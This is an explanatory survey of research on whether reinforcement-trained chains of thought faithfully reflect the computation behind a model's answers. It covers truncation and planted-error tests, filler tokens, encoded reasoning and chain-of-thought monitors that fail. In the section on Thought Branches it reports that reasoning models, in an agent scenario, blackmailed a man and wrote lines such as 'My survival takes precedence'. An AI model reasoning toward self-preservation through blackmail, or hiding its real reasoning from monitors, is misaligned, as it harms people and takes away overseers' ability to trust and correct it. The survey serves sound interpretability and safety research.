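# Do reinforcement-trained chains of thought reflect the concepts that drive a model's answer?

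## What is being asked, and what each answer would predict

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before giving its answer. Its chain of thought is everything it writes between the question and the final answer. This may be one line for a simple arithmetic problem, and it can fill many pages for a competition problem. It tends to read like a person thinking aloud, with checks, false starts and an occasional "wait".

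Many people treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to understand the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so. Safety researchers want to use chains of thought for monitoring instead. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose automated monitors that read the chain for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

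Both uses assume that the concepts in the text are the ones that produced the answer. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement, with a reward that depends on whether the answer is right. They mostly do not train the text to reflect the concepts that produced the answer.

### One token at a time

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. It then passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Part of this computation, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position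 into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model draws one token, with the odds set by the scores, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The vectors computed along the way are called the model's activations.

Attention at each layer can only read what earlier positions held at that same depth. A result that first appears at layer 50 is therefore available to higher layers at later positions, but not to layer 10. The model can only get that result back to the earlier layers by writing it down, because written tokens enter at the first layer. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text at some point, which makes the chain of thought a kind of working memory.

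Besides the written words, the model's memory includes its activations at earlier positions. Later positions use these activations, which hold far more information than the word produced at each position. A stretch of written reasoning can therefore pass on the results of computation that its words do not express.

A model asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 might write the steps 21, 42, 49. Once it has written "21", it can read that number from the first layer onward when it does the doubling. But it may not use the written number, because a strong model can do the sum without it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the internals of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 when given this sum with no room for written steps, and that researchers could find 21 and 42 in its activations before it answered. The same three numbers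 in a chain of thought could therefore be the calculation itself, or a report of one done in the activations.

### What outcome reward pays for

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer passes a check. A simple example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and a rule-based program compared each final answer with the known one or, for code, ran it against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, was given for putting the reasoning between two tags. DeepSeek put no other constraint on what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

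The algorithm that turns such rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It grades each output against the others for the same question. If the outputs in a group of G earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

In the usual binary form, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, r is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Here are four invented chains for the running sum:

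| Chain | Written steps (invented) | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 17 = 21; 21 × 2 = 42; 42 + 7 = 49 | 49 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 4 + 17 = 21; 21 × 2 = 44; 44 + 7 = 49 | 49 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 4 + 17 = 21; 2 + 7 = 9; 21 × 9 = 189 | 189 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4 + 17 = 22; 22 × 2 = 44; 44 + 7 = 51 | 51 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is also 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus one. GRPO then assigns each output's advantage to every token in that output. Chain B contains two errors that cancel, and training reinforces its false line "21 × 2 = 44" as strongly as the true line in chain A. Training also discourages the true line "4 + 17 = 21" in chain C, along with the rest of that chain.

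If three of four answers are right, each right answer would get an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, counts the first effect as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

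The update itself works on ratios. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the new version of the model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the sample. For each token GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

For a token with positive advantage, the first part grows as the token becomes more likely and stops growing once ρ reaches 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. It is the only term here that keeps the wording near ordinary prose, but it does so weakly. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, and many implementations drop the term altogether, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

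Nothing in these formulas compares the text with the activations. True steps appear more often in chains that reach the right answer, so over many samples they should become more common relative to false ones. But a chain with correct arithmetic can still misdescribe how the model got to 49, and the reward is the same either way. Text also earns the reward if it helps only by giving the model more positions to compute at, or if it makes no difference but happens to precede a right answer. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which scores each written step, but this does not obviously help, because a step can earn a good score for advancing the solution without being the step the model used.

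Korbak and colleagues argue that no one grades the chain of thought directly during reinforcement training, much as no one grades the activations. Training shapes the chain only through its contribution to a rewarded answer, so there is no pressure to make it look harmless, unlike everything an ordinary chatbot writes. I find this a fair argument against a motive to conceal but a weak argument for accuracy, since the lack of grading also removes any pressure to be accurate.

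In practice, training also departs from the recipe. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added two rewards that act on how the text looks. The first rewarded the share of words in the target language, because the earlier model mixed English and Chinese, and it slightly reduced performance. The second rewarded harmlessness and covered the whole response, including the reasoning.

### Concepts, driving and faithfulness

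A concept here is something the model represents internally, such as a spider, the number 21, or the fact that a passage is in Spanish. Researchers usually identify a concept with a direction in the model's activations, which lets them measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and add or remove it.

Finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model is using it to produce its answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages of Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared among its internal concepts whatever the task. When the researchers replaced that concept with "French", the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so that task did not depend on the concept.

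A concept drives the answer if changing it inside the model, with the rest held fixed, changes the answer in the way the concept predicts. In the running sum, replacing 21 with 31 should give 31 × 2 + 7 = 69. If the model outputs 12, the change may only have disrupted the model's computation.

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the computation behind the answer. In the standard treatment, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges can rate only plausibility, because anyone who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right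 and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better by learning to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights don't show how the system decided.

A chain can be faithful without being correct. Suppose the model adds 4 and 17 internally, gets 22, and writes chain D. The chain faithfully reports wrong arithmetic. Barez and colleagues would not call it faithful, because they require sound reasoning, causal relevance (reversing a step should change the conclusion) and completeness. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower sense suits this question better, because a reader who wants to know why a model went wrong needs a faithful account of the error.

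Legibility means only that a person can read the text. A chain written in a private code might contain the whole computation, but a reader couldn't use it. Completeness is harder to separate from faithfulness, and people disagree about how much of it to require. Barez and colleagues want a chain to include all the relevant causes, but not a written step for every internal one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to them, states in its subtitle that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. Much of the disagreement over hint experiments comes from this difference in definition.

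### The case against reading the text as an explanation

Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect, even before any testing, that a chain of thought will leave out some of the model's computation. A transformer computes in many components at once, while text presents one step after another. Faced with 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the fact, recognise the eight times table and compute the division in parallel. A single line of working can describe at most one of these routes. If one route fails, another can supply the answer, which would explain why deleting a written step often doesn't change the answer.

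In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table with features for addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. That explanation was plausible but unfaithful, though the model gave it after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer.

The argument shows that a chain will almost never be complete, but not that its steps are false or have no effect. Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out that any explanation short enough to be useful loses information, so a counterexample can always be found. They called for degrees of faithfulness by task and by input instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Backup routes also mean that a step may have driven the answer even if a second route takes over when the step is removed.

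The examples are also small enough for a model to solve in one pass through its layers. On longer problems, the architecture argument from Korbak and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion, because some intermediate results have to go through the text. Barez and colleagues list the view that the chain is part of the computation on hard tasks, and they accept that faithfulness has to be judged task by task. They conclude more firmly that causal influence is not enough for faithfulness, because a step can affect the answer while the chain leaves out other causes.

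### Four accounts and their predictions

Suppose a model has written 21, 42, 49. On the most favourable account, the text reflects the concepts the model used to reach its answer, so the model computed 21, wrote it, and used it to get 42.

The model may instead reach its answer first and then write text that rationalises it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning and defines it as reasoning that the model did not need at all to reach its answer.

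The tokens could also help through something other than their ordinary meaning. The same paper distinguishes two forms of this. In internalised reasoning, the model uses the extra computation at each position without expressing it in words. In encoded reasoning, the model's progress depends on conventions beyond ordinary meaning, such as a codebook, so a reader who takes the words literally misses the reasoning.

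Finally, the text may be accurate but leave out a factor that decided the answer. For example, the question might come with a note giving 49 as the answer key. The model computes 21 and 42 as written, but the last addition is inconclusive, and the note leads it to answer 49. Every line of the text is accurate, but none mentions the note.

The table gives each account's predictions for the sum, not observed results. The replacement of 21 by 31 is a made-up example.

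| Account | Cut the chain short | Reword it, same meaning | Add a hint to the question | Exchange 21 for 31 inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text names the working concepts | Answer suffers until the needed steps are there | Answer stays | If the hint changes the answer, the text mentions it | Later steps become 62 and 69, answer 69 |
| The answer came first | Answer stays 49 | Answer stays | Answer can follow the hint, with steps made to fit | Answer stays 49; changing the early 49 changes it |
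| The tokens help, but not through their meaning | Answer suffers; filler of equal length restores it unless there is a code | Answer stays, or fails if there is a code | No firm prediction about mention | No reliable move to 69 from changing the concept the word names |
| The text is true but leaves something out | Answer suffers, unless the missing factor is enough alone | Answer stays | Answer can follow the hint, and the text is silent | Answer moves towards 69; changing the missing factor moves it too |

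No single column separates all four rows. Rewording mainly helps detect codes. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reasoned that a paraphrase ending halfway through a chain would corrupt a hidden message and force the model to redo its work. Cutting can make a chain look more faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a version that replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This removes both the meaning and nearly all the token positions, so the answer could change because the model needed the content of the steps or only because it needed the extra tokens for computation.

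Different accounts can hold for different tasks. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks a model can do only by thinking out loud (necessity) from tasks where it merely tends to think out loud (propensity). For a model like Claude Opus 4.5, the running sum is a case of propensity, but a sum with fifty nested brackets might be a case of necessity. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 puzzle tasks and found that the chain of thought mattered to the answer on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

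The accounts can also be true of different parts of the same chain. A model might need to write 21 and 42 to reach 49, and might then add "Let me check: 42 plus 7 is 49, yes." If nothing in that last line could have changed the answer, the chain starts as calculation and ends as rationalisation, and a single score for the whole text would average the two.

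## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Researchers can test whether a model needs its chain of thought by cutting the chain short. Suppose a model writes a full chain of T tokens and answers 49. The researchers cut the chain after k tokens, close the reasoning, add a phrase such as "The final answer is:", and record p_k, the probability that the model now gives to 49. Repeating this for increasing values of k gives a curve. The curve starts low and rises as the necessary steps are included if the model needed the text, but it is high from the start if the model could have answered 49 straight away.

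### Scoring the whole chain

Yu and colleagues reduce this curve to one number, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR):

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(Bernoulli(p_k) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T)), summed over k = 1, …, T

Bernoulli(p) is a variable that comes out "yes" with probability p, and here "yes" means that the model answers 49. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, let m be the average of p_k and p_T, and let H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is the uncertainty (entropy) of a yes-or-no variable. Then

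JS = H(m) − ½[H(p_k) + H(p_T)]

This is zero when p_k equals p_T, and with base-2 logarithms it cannot exceed 1. Here it is for two invented chains of four tokens, one that the model needs and one that is decorative:

| Tokens kept | Needed chain: p_k | JS | Decorative chain: p_k | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.620 | 0.93 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.620 | 0.94 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.205 | 0.95 | 0 |
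| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **CIR (average)** | | **0.36** | | **0.0004** |

In the top row of the needed chain, m is 0.525, so JS is 0.998 − ½(0.469 + 0.286), or about 0.62.

Because CIR is an average over tokens, it also depends on how much the model writes after it has settled on an answer. Suppose the needed chain continued with twelve more tokens of checking, with p_k at 0.95 throughout. The model would need the early tokens as much as before, but CIR would fall from 0.36 to 0.09, and Yu and colleagues treat anything under 0.15 as low. Reasoning models do a lot of checking, so the p_k curve is worth looking at before trusting the score.

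Models are mostly trained on complete chains, so cutting one short and asking for an answer also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of text. A low p_k might mean that the model lacks a step, or only that the format disrupted its answer.

CIR measures whether the model uses the text. To measure whether anyone else could follow it, Yu and colleagues define Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). They delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain and give what is left to a second model, GPT-4o mini. This verifier answers twice, once with the question and the chain and once with the chain alone. SR is 1 if its two answers agree and 0 if they don't, and the score for a task is the average.

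A chain can pass one measure and fail the other. For example, a model might be able to solve the running example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, without writing anything. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21; 21 × 2 = 42; 42 + 7", the verifier gets 49 with or without the question, so SR is 1, but CIR is near zero because the model didn't need the text. If a weaker model writes "Do the bracket, scale it, then add the rest" and fails without that line, CIR is high. But SR is 0, because the line contains no numbers and the verifier can't recover 49 from it alone.

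SR is lenient. It compares only final answers, so a chain with missing steps can pass. A chain that merely copies the question can also pass, since the verifier then has the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore added a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question. They built the two measures to track models during training, when either can fall while accuracy rises.

### Planting an error

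One can also change a step instead of removing it. In the running sum, a researcher can replace "4 + 17 = 21" with "4 + 17 = 24", delete the later lines so that the model can't copy the old 42 or 49 from them, and let the model continue. If the model uses the written 24, it will double it, add 7 and answer 55. An answer of 55 is better evidence than some other changed answer, because a strange line can confuse a model that isn't using the number in it.

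Both tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham and colleagues prompted a 175-billion-parameter chat model to think step by step on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains for each question, typically four sentences long, and cut each chain after every sentence. For the error test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the chat model continued the chain from there. One question said that 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The edit changed 24 to 20, and the chat model then computed 6 per cent. Since that was not an option, it chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2.

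They scored each task by the area over a curve. The curve plots how often the altered chain gave the same answer as the original one, so a score of 0 means that the answer never changed. Four of the eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Score, cutting | Score, planted error | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
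| LogiQA (civil-service logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent on the three tasks with the lowest scores. LogiQA was unusual in that the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. So we can't infer whether a model relies on its chain from whether the chain improves accuracy.

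Model size also mattered: on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, the chain mattered less as models got larger and as sums got easier. This is probably because a model relies on its chain when it can't do the task without one. If so, a low score on ARC Easy applies only to this model on this task. Lanham and colleagues also note that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning to check these scores against.

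### Models that repair the damage

Their chat model had not learned to reason through outcome rewards. Models that learned this way, or from the outputs of such models, react differently to planted errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve (600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic). They altered each model's own chain at one of five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through, and sampled eight continuations. The seven kinds of alteration included a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. A perfect score required at least five of the eight continuations to be right on every problem, and in most cases the models came close. Early alterations did more harm than late ones, and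 smaller models recovered less well.

Reasoning models can reach the same answer after a planted error by correcting the error, so the 2023 scoring would be wrong here to count an unchanged answer as a sign that the chain doesn't matter. von Recum and colleagues found that the models often recovered through short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". They also found that inserted noise and errors could add more than 200 per cent to the length of the chain, which indicates that the models were responding to the inserted text. Reasoning models are also good at spotting mistakes. On a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44 per cent of the time and QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, 90 per cent.

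So researchers need to read the continuation as well as the answer. After "4 + 17 = 24", a model may write "24 × 2 = 48" and answer 55, in which case it used the written number. It may write "wait, 4 + 17 is 21" and answer 49, in which case it detected and corrected the error. Or it may write "24 × 2 = 42" without comment and answer 49. Only the third case suggests that the model calculated the answer outside the text, and a score based on final answers can't distinguish it from the second.

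### Which sentences matter

Only some of the sentences in a chain of several thousand tokens matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of each sentence separately. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and ten hard mathematics problems that it solves 25 to 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, which gave them 20 chains averaging 144 sentences.

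They first tried the cutting test, interrupting the model before and after each sentence and forcing 100 answers each time. Sentences that carry out a calculation changed the forced answers most. But this method can miss the effect of earlier decisions. If a model decides early on to use a certain formula and reaches the result 50 sentences later, the forced answers will be wrong until then. The final calculation will therefore appear to determine the answer, even though it was bound to follow once the model had chosen the formula.

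Their alternative is to let the model finish. They go back to the start of sentence S, have the model write a new sentence T and everything after it, and do this 100 times. They keep the runs in which T differs in meaning from S, which they judge with a second model that turns sentences into vectors and compares them. The importance of S is then

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ]

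Here A is the final answer in runs that contain S, and A′ is the final answer in runs where something else replaces it. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. In an invented example, the model is right in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence. The importance is 0.51 (using natural logarithms) if the model is right in 50 of 100 runs without the sentence, and 0.002 if it is right in 88.

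On this measure, sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack mattered most, ahead of calculations and recalled facts. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumes that each of the five base-16 digits needs four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, which gives 419,430 and leads it to the correct answer. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled from each sentence, the share of correct answers fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13. Forced answers did not show the jump, because the model had not yet calculated anything at sentence 13.

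They then looked for links between sentences by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and measuring how much the later ones changed. In the same chain, this linked the decision to recheck the 20 to a sentence some 30 sentences later containing the observation that 19 and 20 disagree. These links agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 (1 is perfect agreement).

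Both methods can underestimate the importance of repeated content. If a model needs the number 21 and writes it in two places, deleting either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so each looks unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues list such cases among their limitations, along with error correction, which they did not examine. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem in *Thought Branches*. Whenever the content of a removed sentence reappeared later, they resampled at that point too, and repeated this until it no longer reappeared. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this takes, and they measure the sentence's importance only on runs where its content is entirely absent.

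Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. They collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Many of the chains contain sentences that seem to state the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds, fewer than for any other kind, and removing them produced a divergence in outcomes of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail took more rounds to remove and had larger effects. The researchers conclude that the talk of survival is mostly rationalisation. The result shows that those sentences had little effect, but something like self-preservation could still have been at work in the activations, since the concept behind a sentence can remain after the sentence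 is deleted.

*Thought Branches* also gives a reason to distrust planted text. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the researchers inserted sentences that might talk the model out of the behaviour, for example by expressing doubt. They wrote some by hand, took some from other chains, and got others by resampling until the model produced a sentence with the right meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases removed the behaviour altogether. In the blackmail chains, a handwritten sentence had no effect even on the text around it 24.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for a resampled one. A resampled sentence may bring other content with it, such as the start of a different plan, which could explain part of the gap. Still, when a planted error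 doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use its text.

### The route through the text and the shortcut past it

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) leave the chain's words unchanged, unlike the tests so far, and measure the routes by which the question can affect the answer. Information can go from the question (P, for prompt) through the chain (C) to the answer (A), or directly from P to A, because a transformer can attend to the question while it writes the answer. They define a faithful chain by three criteria. It should be sufficient, meaning that C leaves little uncertainty about A; complete, meaning that P adds almost nothing about A once C is known; and necessary, meaning that changing C changes A.

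They measure sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the chain. For the other two properties, they use attention masks that stop the answer positions from attending to certain earlier positions. Masking the question forces the model to answer from the chain. If the probabilities of the possible answers barely change, the model made little use of a shortcut from the question directly to the answer. Masking the chain forces the model to answer from the question, and a large change in the probabilities should mean that the chain was necessary.

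They also have a version based on gradients. For each token t, let g_t be the size of the change in the model's loss on the answer for a tiny change in that token's input vector. Then

shortcut score = (sum of g_t over the question) / (sum of g_t over question, chain and answer)

and the necessity score has the same form, with the chain's tokens in the numerator.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B graduate-level science questions with a hint attached, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen and 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek, so a good measure should rank Qwen higher. The sufficiency and gradient measures did, but the necessity measure that masks the chain ranked DeepSeek higher, by a statistically significant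 margin. This is possibly because the hint is part of the question, so a model can still read it and give the same answer with the chain masked, even if it had properly worked the hint into its original chain. The mask-based shortcut measure became erratic once a model was almost certain of its answer, as models usually are after reinforcement training.

This is thin support for the measures that ranked the models correctly, because there were only two models and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have put them in the right order half the time. The gradient scores also add up contributions over tokens, so a long chain can receive a larger share just because it is long. Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests, though they rely on them to judge a training method that discourages the shortcut.

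A deeper limit comes from the architecture. Masking the question hides it from the answer positions, but they still have access to the activations at the chain's positions, which the model computed with the question in view. In the running sum, the position where the model writes "bracket" might encode the number 21. The masked model would still answer 49, and the chain would count as complete even though no reader could get 49 from it. Masking therefore tests whether information passes through the chain's positions, which can happen without the words expressing it. The sufficiency measure is less affected because it gives a different model only the words.

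### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around many of these difficulties in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument and test it in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. The argument is that most of the known cases in which a chain failed to mention what decided the answer come from tasks the model could do without writing out its reasoning, so it may have reached its answer first and written the reasoning to fit. If a task is too hard for that, the computation has to run through the text, where a monitor can see it. The experiments by Emmons and colleagues supported this, since monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect where the chain was necessary.

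To apply this argument, researchers must establish that a task is too hard, in practice by measuring the model's no-CoT capability, which is what it can solve without writing any reasoning. Bürger and colleagues force an immediate answer and call the chain necessary if the model is right less than 1 per cent of the time. This is the cutting test with the whole chain removed, so it too can underestimate a model that is unfamiliar with the format. The result also applies only to the model tested, since a sum with fifty nested brackets may be too hard for that model but easy for a later one.

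The argument is weaker where it infers that a reader can see the computation because it runs through the text. If cutting the chain of thought ruins the answer, the model was using something in the chain, but not necessarily the ordinary meaning of its words. Even when the model does use the steps as they read, other things may also have influenced its answer.

Bürger and colleagues found that this last possibility is real. One of their tasks gives a model 22 facts about a patient, from laboratory values to age and sex, and asks which of ten thyroid conditions the patient has. They delete one fact and compare how often the model reaches the correct diagnosis. Let p₁ be the rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. Then

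R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. If the model is right in 50 of 100 chains with the patient's sex and in 40 of 100 without it (invented figures), at least 10 of the 50 depended on it, and R is 0.2. A second language model then reads the chains and counts how many use the fact in their reasoning, as opposed to just repeating it from the question. If the chains report their influences properly, that share should be at least R.

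In cases where Qwen3-8B's chain was necessary by the 1 per cent rule, R averaged 19 per cent for the patient's sex and 24 per cent for an entry called "query on thyroxine". The chains almost never used either fact. Post-hoc rationalisation can't explain this, because the model could not reach the diagnosis without writing the chain.

The model might have needed the chain for something else, such as converting units, and used the patient's sex only when giving its answer. To test this, the researchers took chains written without the fact in the question and cut them at the earliest point where the model had settled on an answer. They inserted the fact into the question while holding the chain and its activations fixed. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. So most of the influence came from the fact shifting the reasoning while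 the model was writing it, even though the text did not mention the fact.

Bürger and colleagues think that the model in Emmons and colleagues' experiments very probably had to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor was looking for. They suggest that monitoring will work in such cases but can fail when an influence is spread thinly over steps that are about something else. That would fit both sets of results, but they have not tested it directly, and their models had at most 31 billion parameters. If they are right, a model's need to write out its reasoning helps a monitor much more with long calculations than with biases. A model that has to work through fifty brackets in writing will probably write down the intermediate sums, but it never needs to write a separate line about a small preference for one diagnosis.

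## Does the meaning of the written steps matter?

Cutting a chain of thought can show that the model needed it, but not whether it needed the meaning of the steps or only the extra computation that the additional tokens allow. To separate the two, researchers can replace the chain with different text of the same length in the same position. They then compare the model's accuracy with the replacement text to its accuracy with its own chain and with no chain.

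Three replacements for the original chain are common. Filler is a run of dots or counting numbers, ideally as long as the original. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the words. Reasoning about another problem reads like a real chain but doesn't help answer this question. For the running example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it could be "8, 32, 33", the chain for (3 + 5) × 4 + 1.

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of such sums right with its own chain of thought. The table below shows roughly what accuracies the four accounts would then predict, with a separate row for codes. The figures are invented.

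| Account | No chain | Filler | Paraphrase | Another problem's chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text names the working concepts | 20% | 20% | 90% | 20% or less |
| The answer came first | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The tokens only give room to compute | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The tokens carry a code | 20% | 20% | well below 90% | 20% or less |
| The text is true but leaves something out | 20% | 20% | 90% | 20% or less |

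The first and last rows are identical, so these tests can't reveal an influence that the chain omits. Accuracy can fall below 20 per cent with a borrowed chain because the model may copy its conclusion. A model that answers 33 has used the borrowed chain, but a count of right and wrong answers wouldn't show this. As with cutting, a drop in accuracy may only mean that the unfamiliar input confused the model. The result is easier to interpret when accuracy doesn't drop.

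### Dots in place of steps

When Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots in 2023, their chat model did no better than when it answered immediately. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested whether this was a limit of the architecture. They trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short digit strings and has to output whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The answer is yes for 01, 10, 73 and 27, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to ten in both positions.

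The puzzle suits filler because its parts don't depend on each other. In the solution Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot position uses attention to fetch two inputs and add them. The next layer looks for a third input that completes the sum, and the answer position checks whether any dot found one. The information is carried by the activations at the dot positions, not by the dots themselves. With 12 inputs, the model was right 100 per cent of the time with dots and 66 per cent without them, which is close to guessing, even though training without dots included five times as many passes through the data. With six inputs, the model could learn the task with or without dots.

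The model did not learn to use the dots easily. Half of its training examples had the pairwise sums written out in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent, no better than with immediate answers. They also tried training with written chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, but this did not help the model use the dots in eight of nine runs. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

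Filler also has a theoretical limit. Unlike a written step, a dot doesn't carry a result from the upper layers back to the first, so extra dots let the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with any polynomial number of dots stays in the complexity class TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected is generally thought to lie outside this class, but a model can do it with a long enough written chain. So filler could replace written steps only where the model can do the work in parallel, and could not replace the intermediate results in a sum with arbitrarily deep brackets.

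Newer models do benefit from filler without special training. According to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51 per cent when it was first given a string of counting numbers. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. Redwood's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, reports large gains for the most capable models on questions that link several facts.

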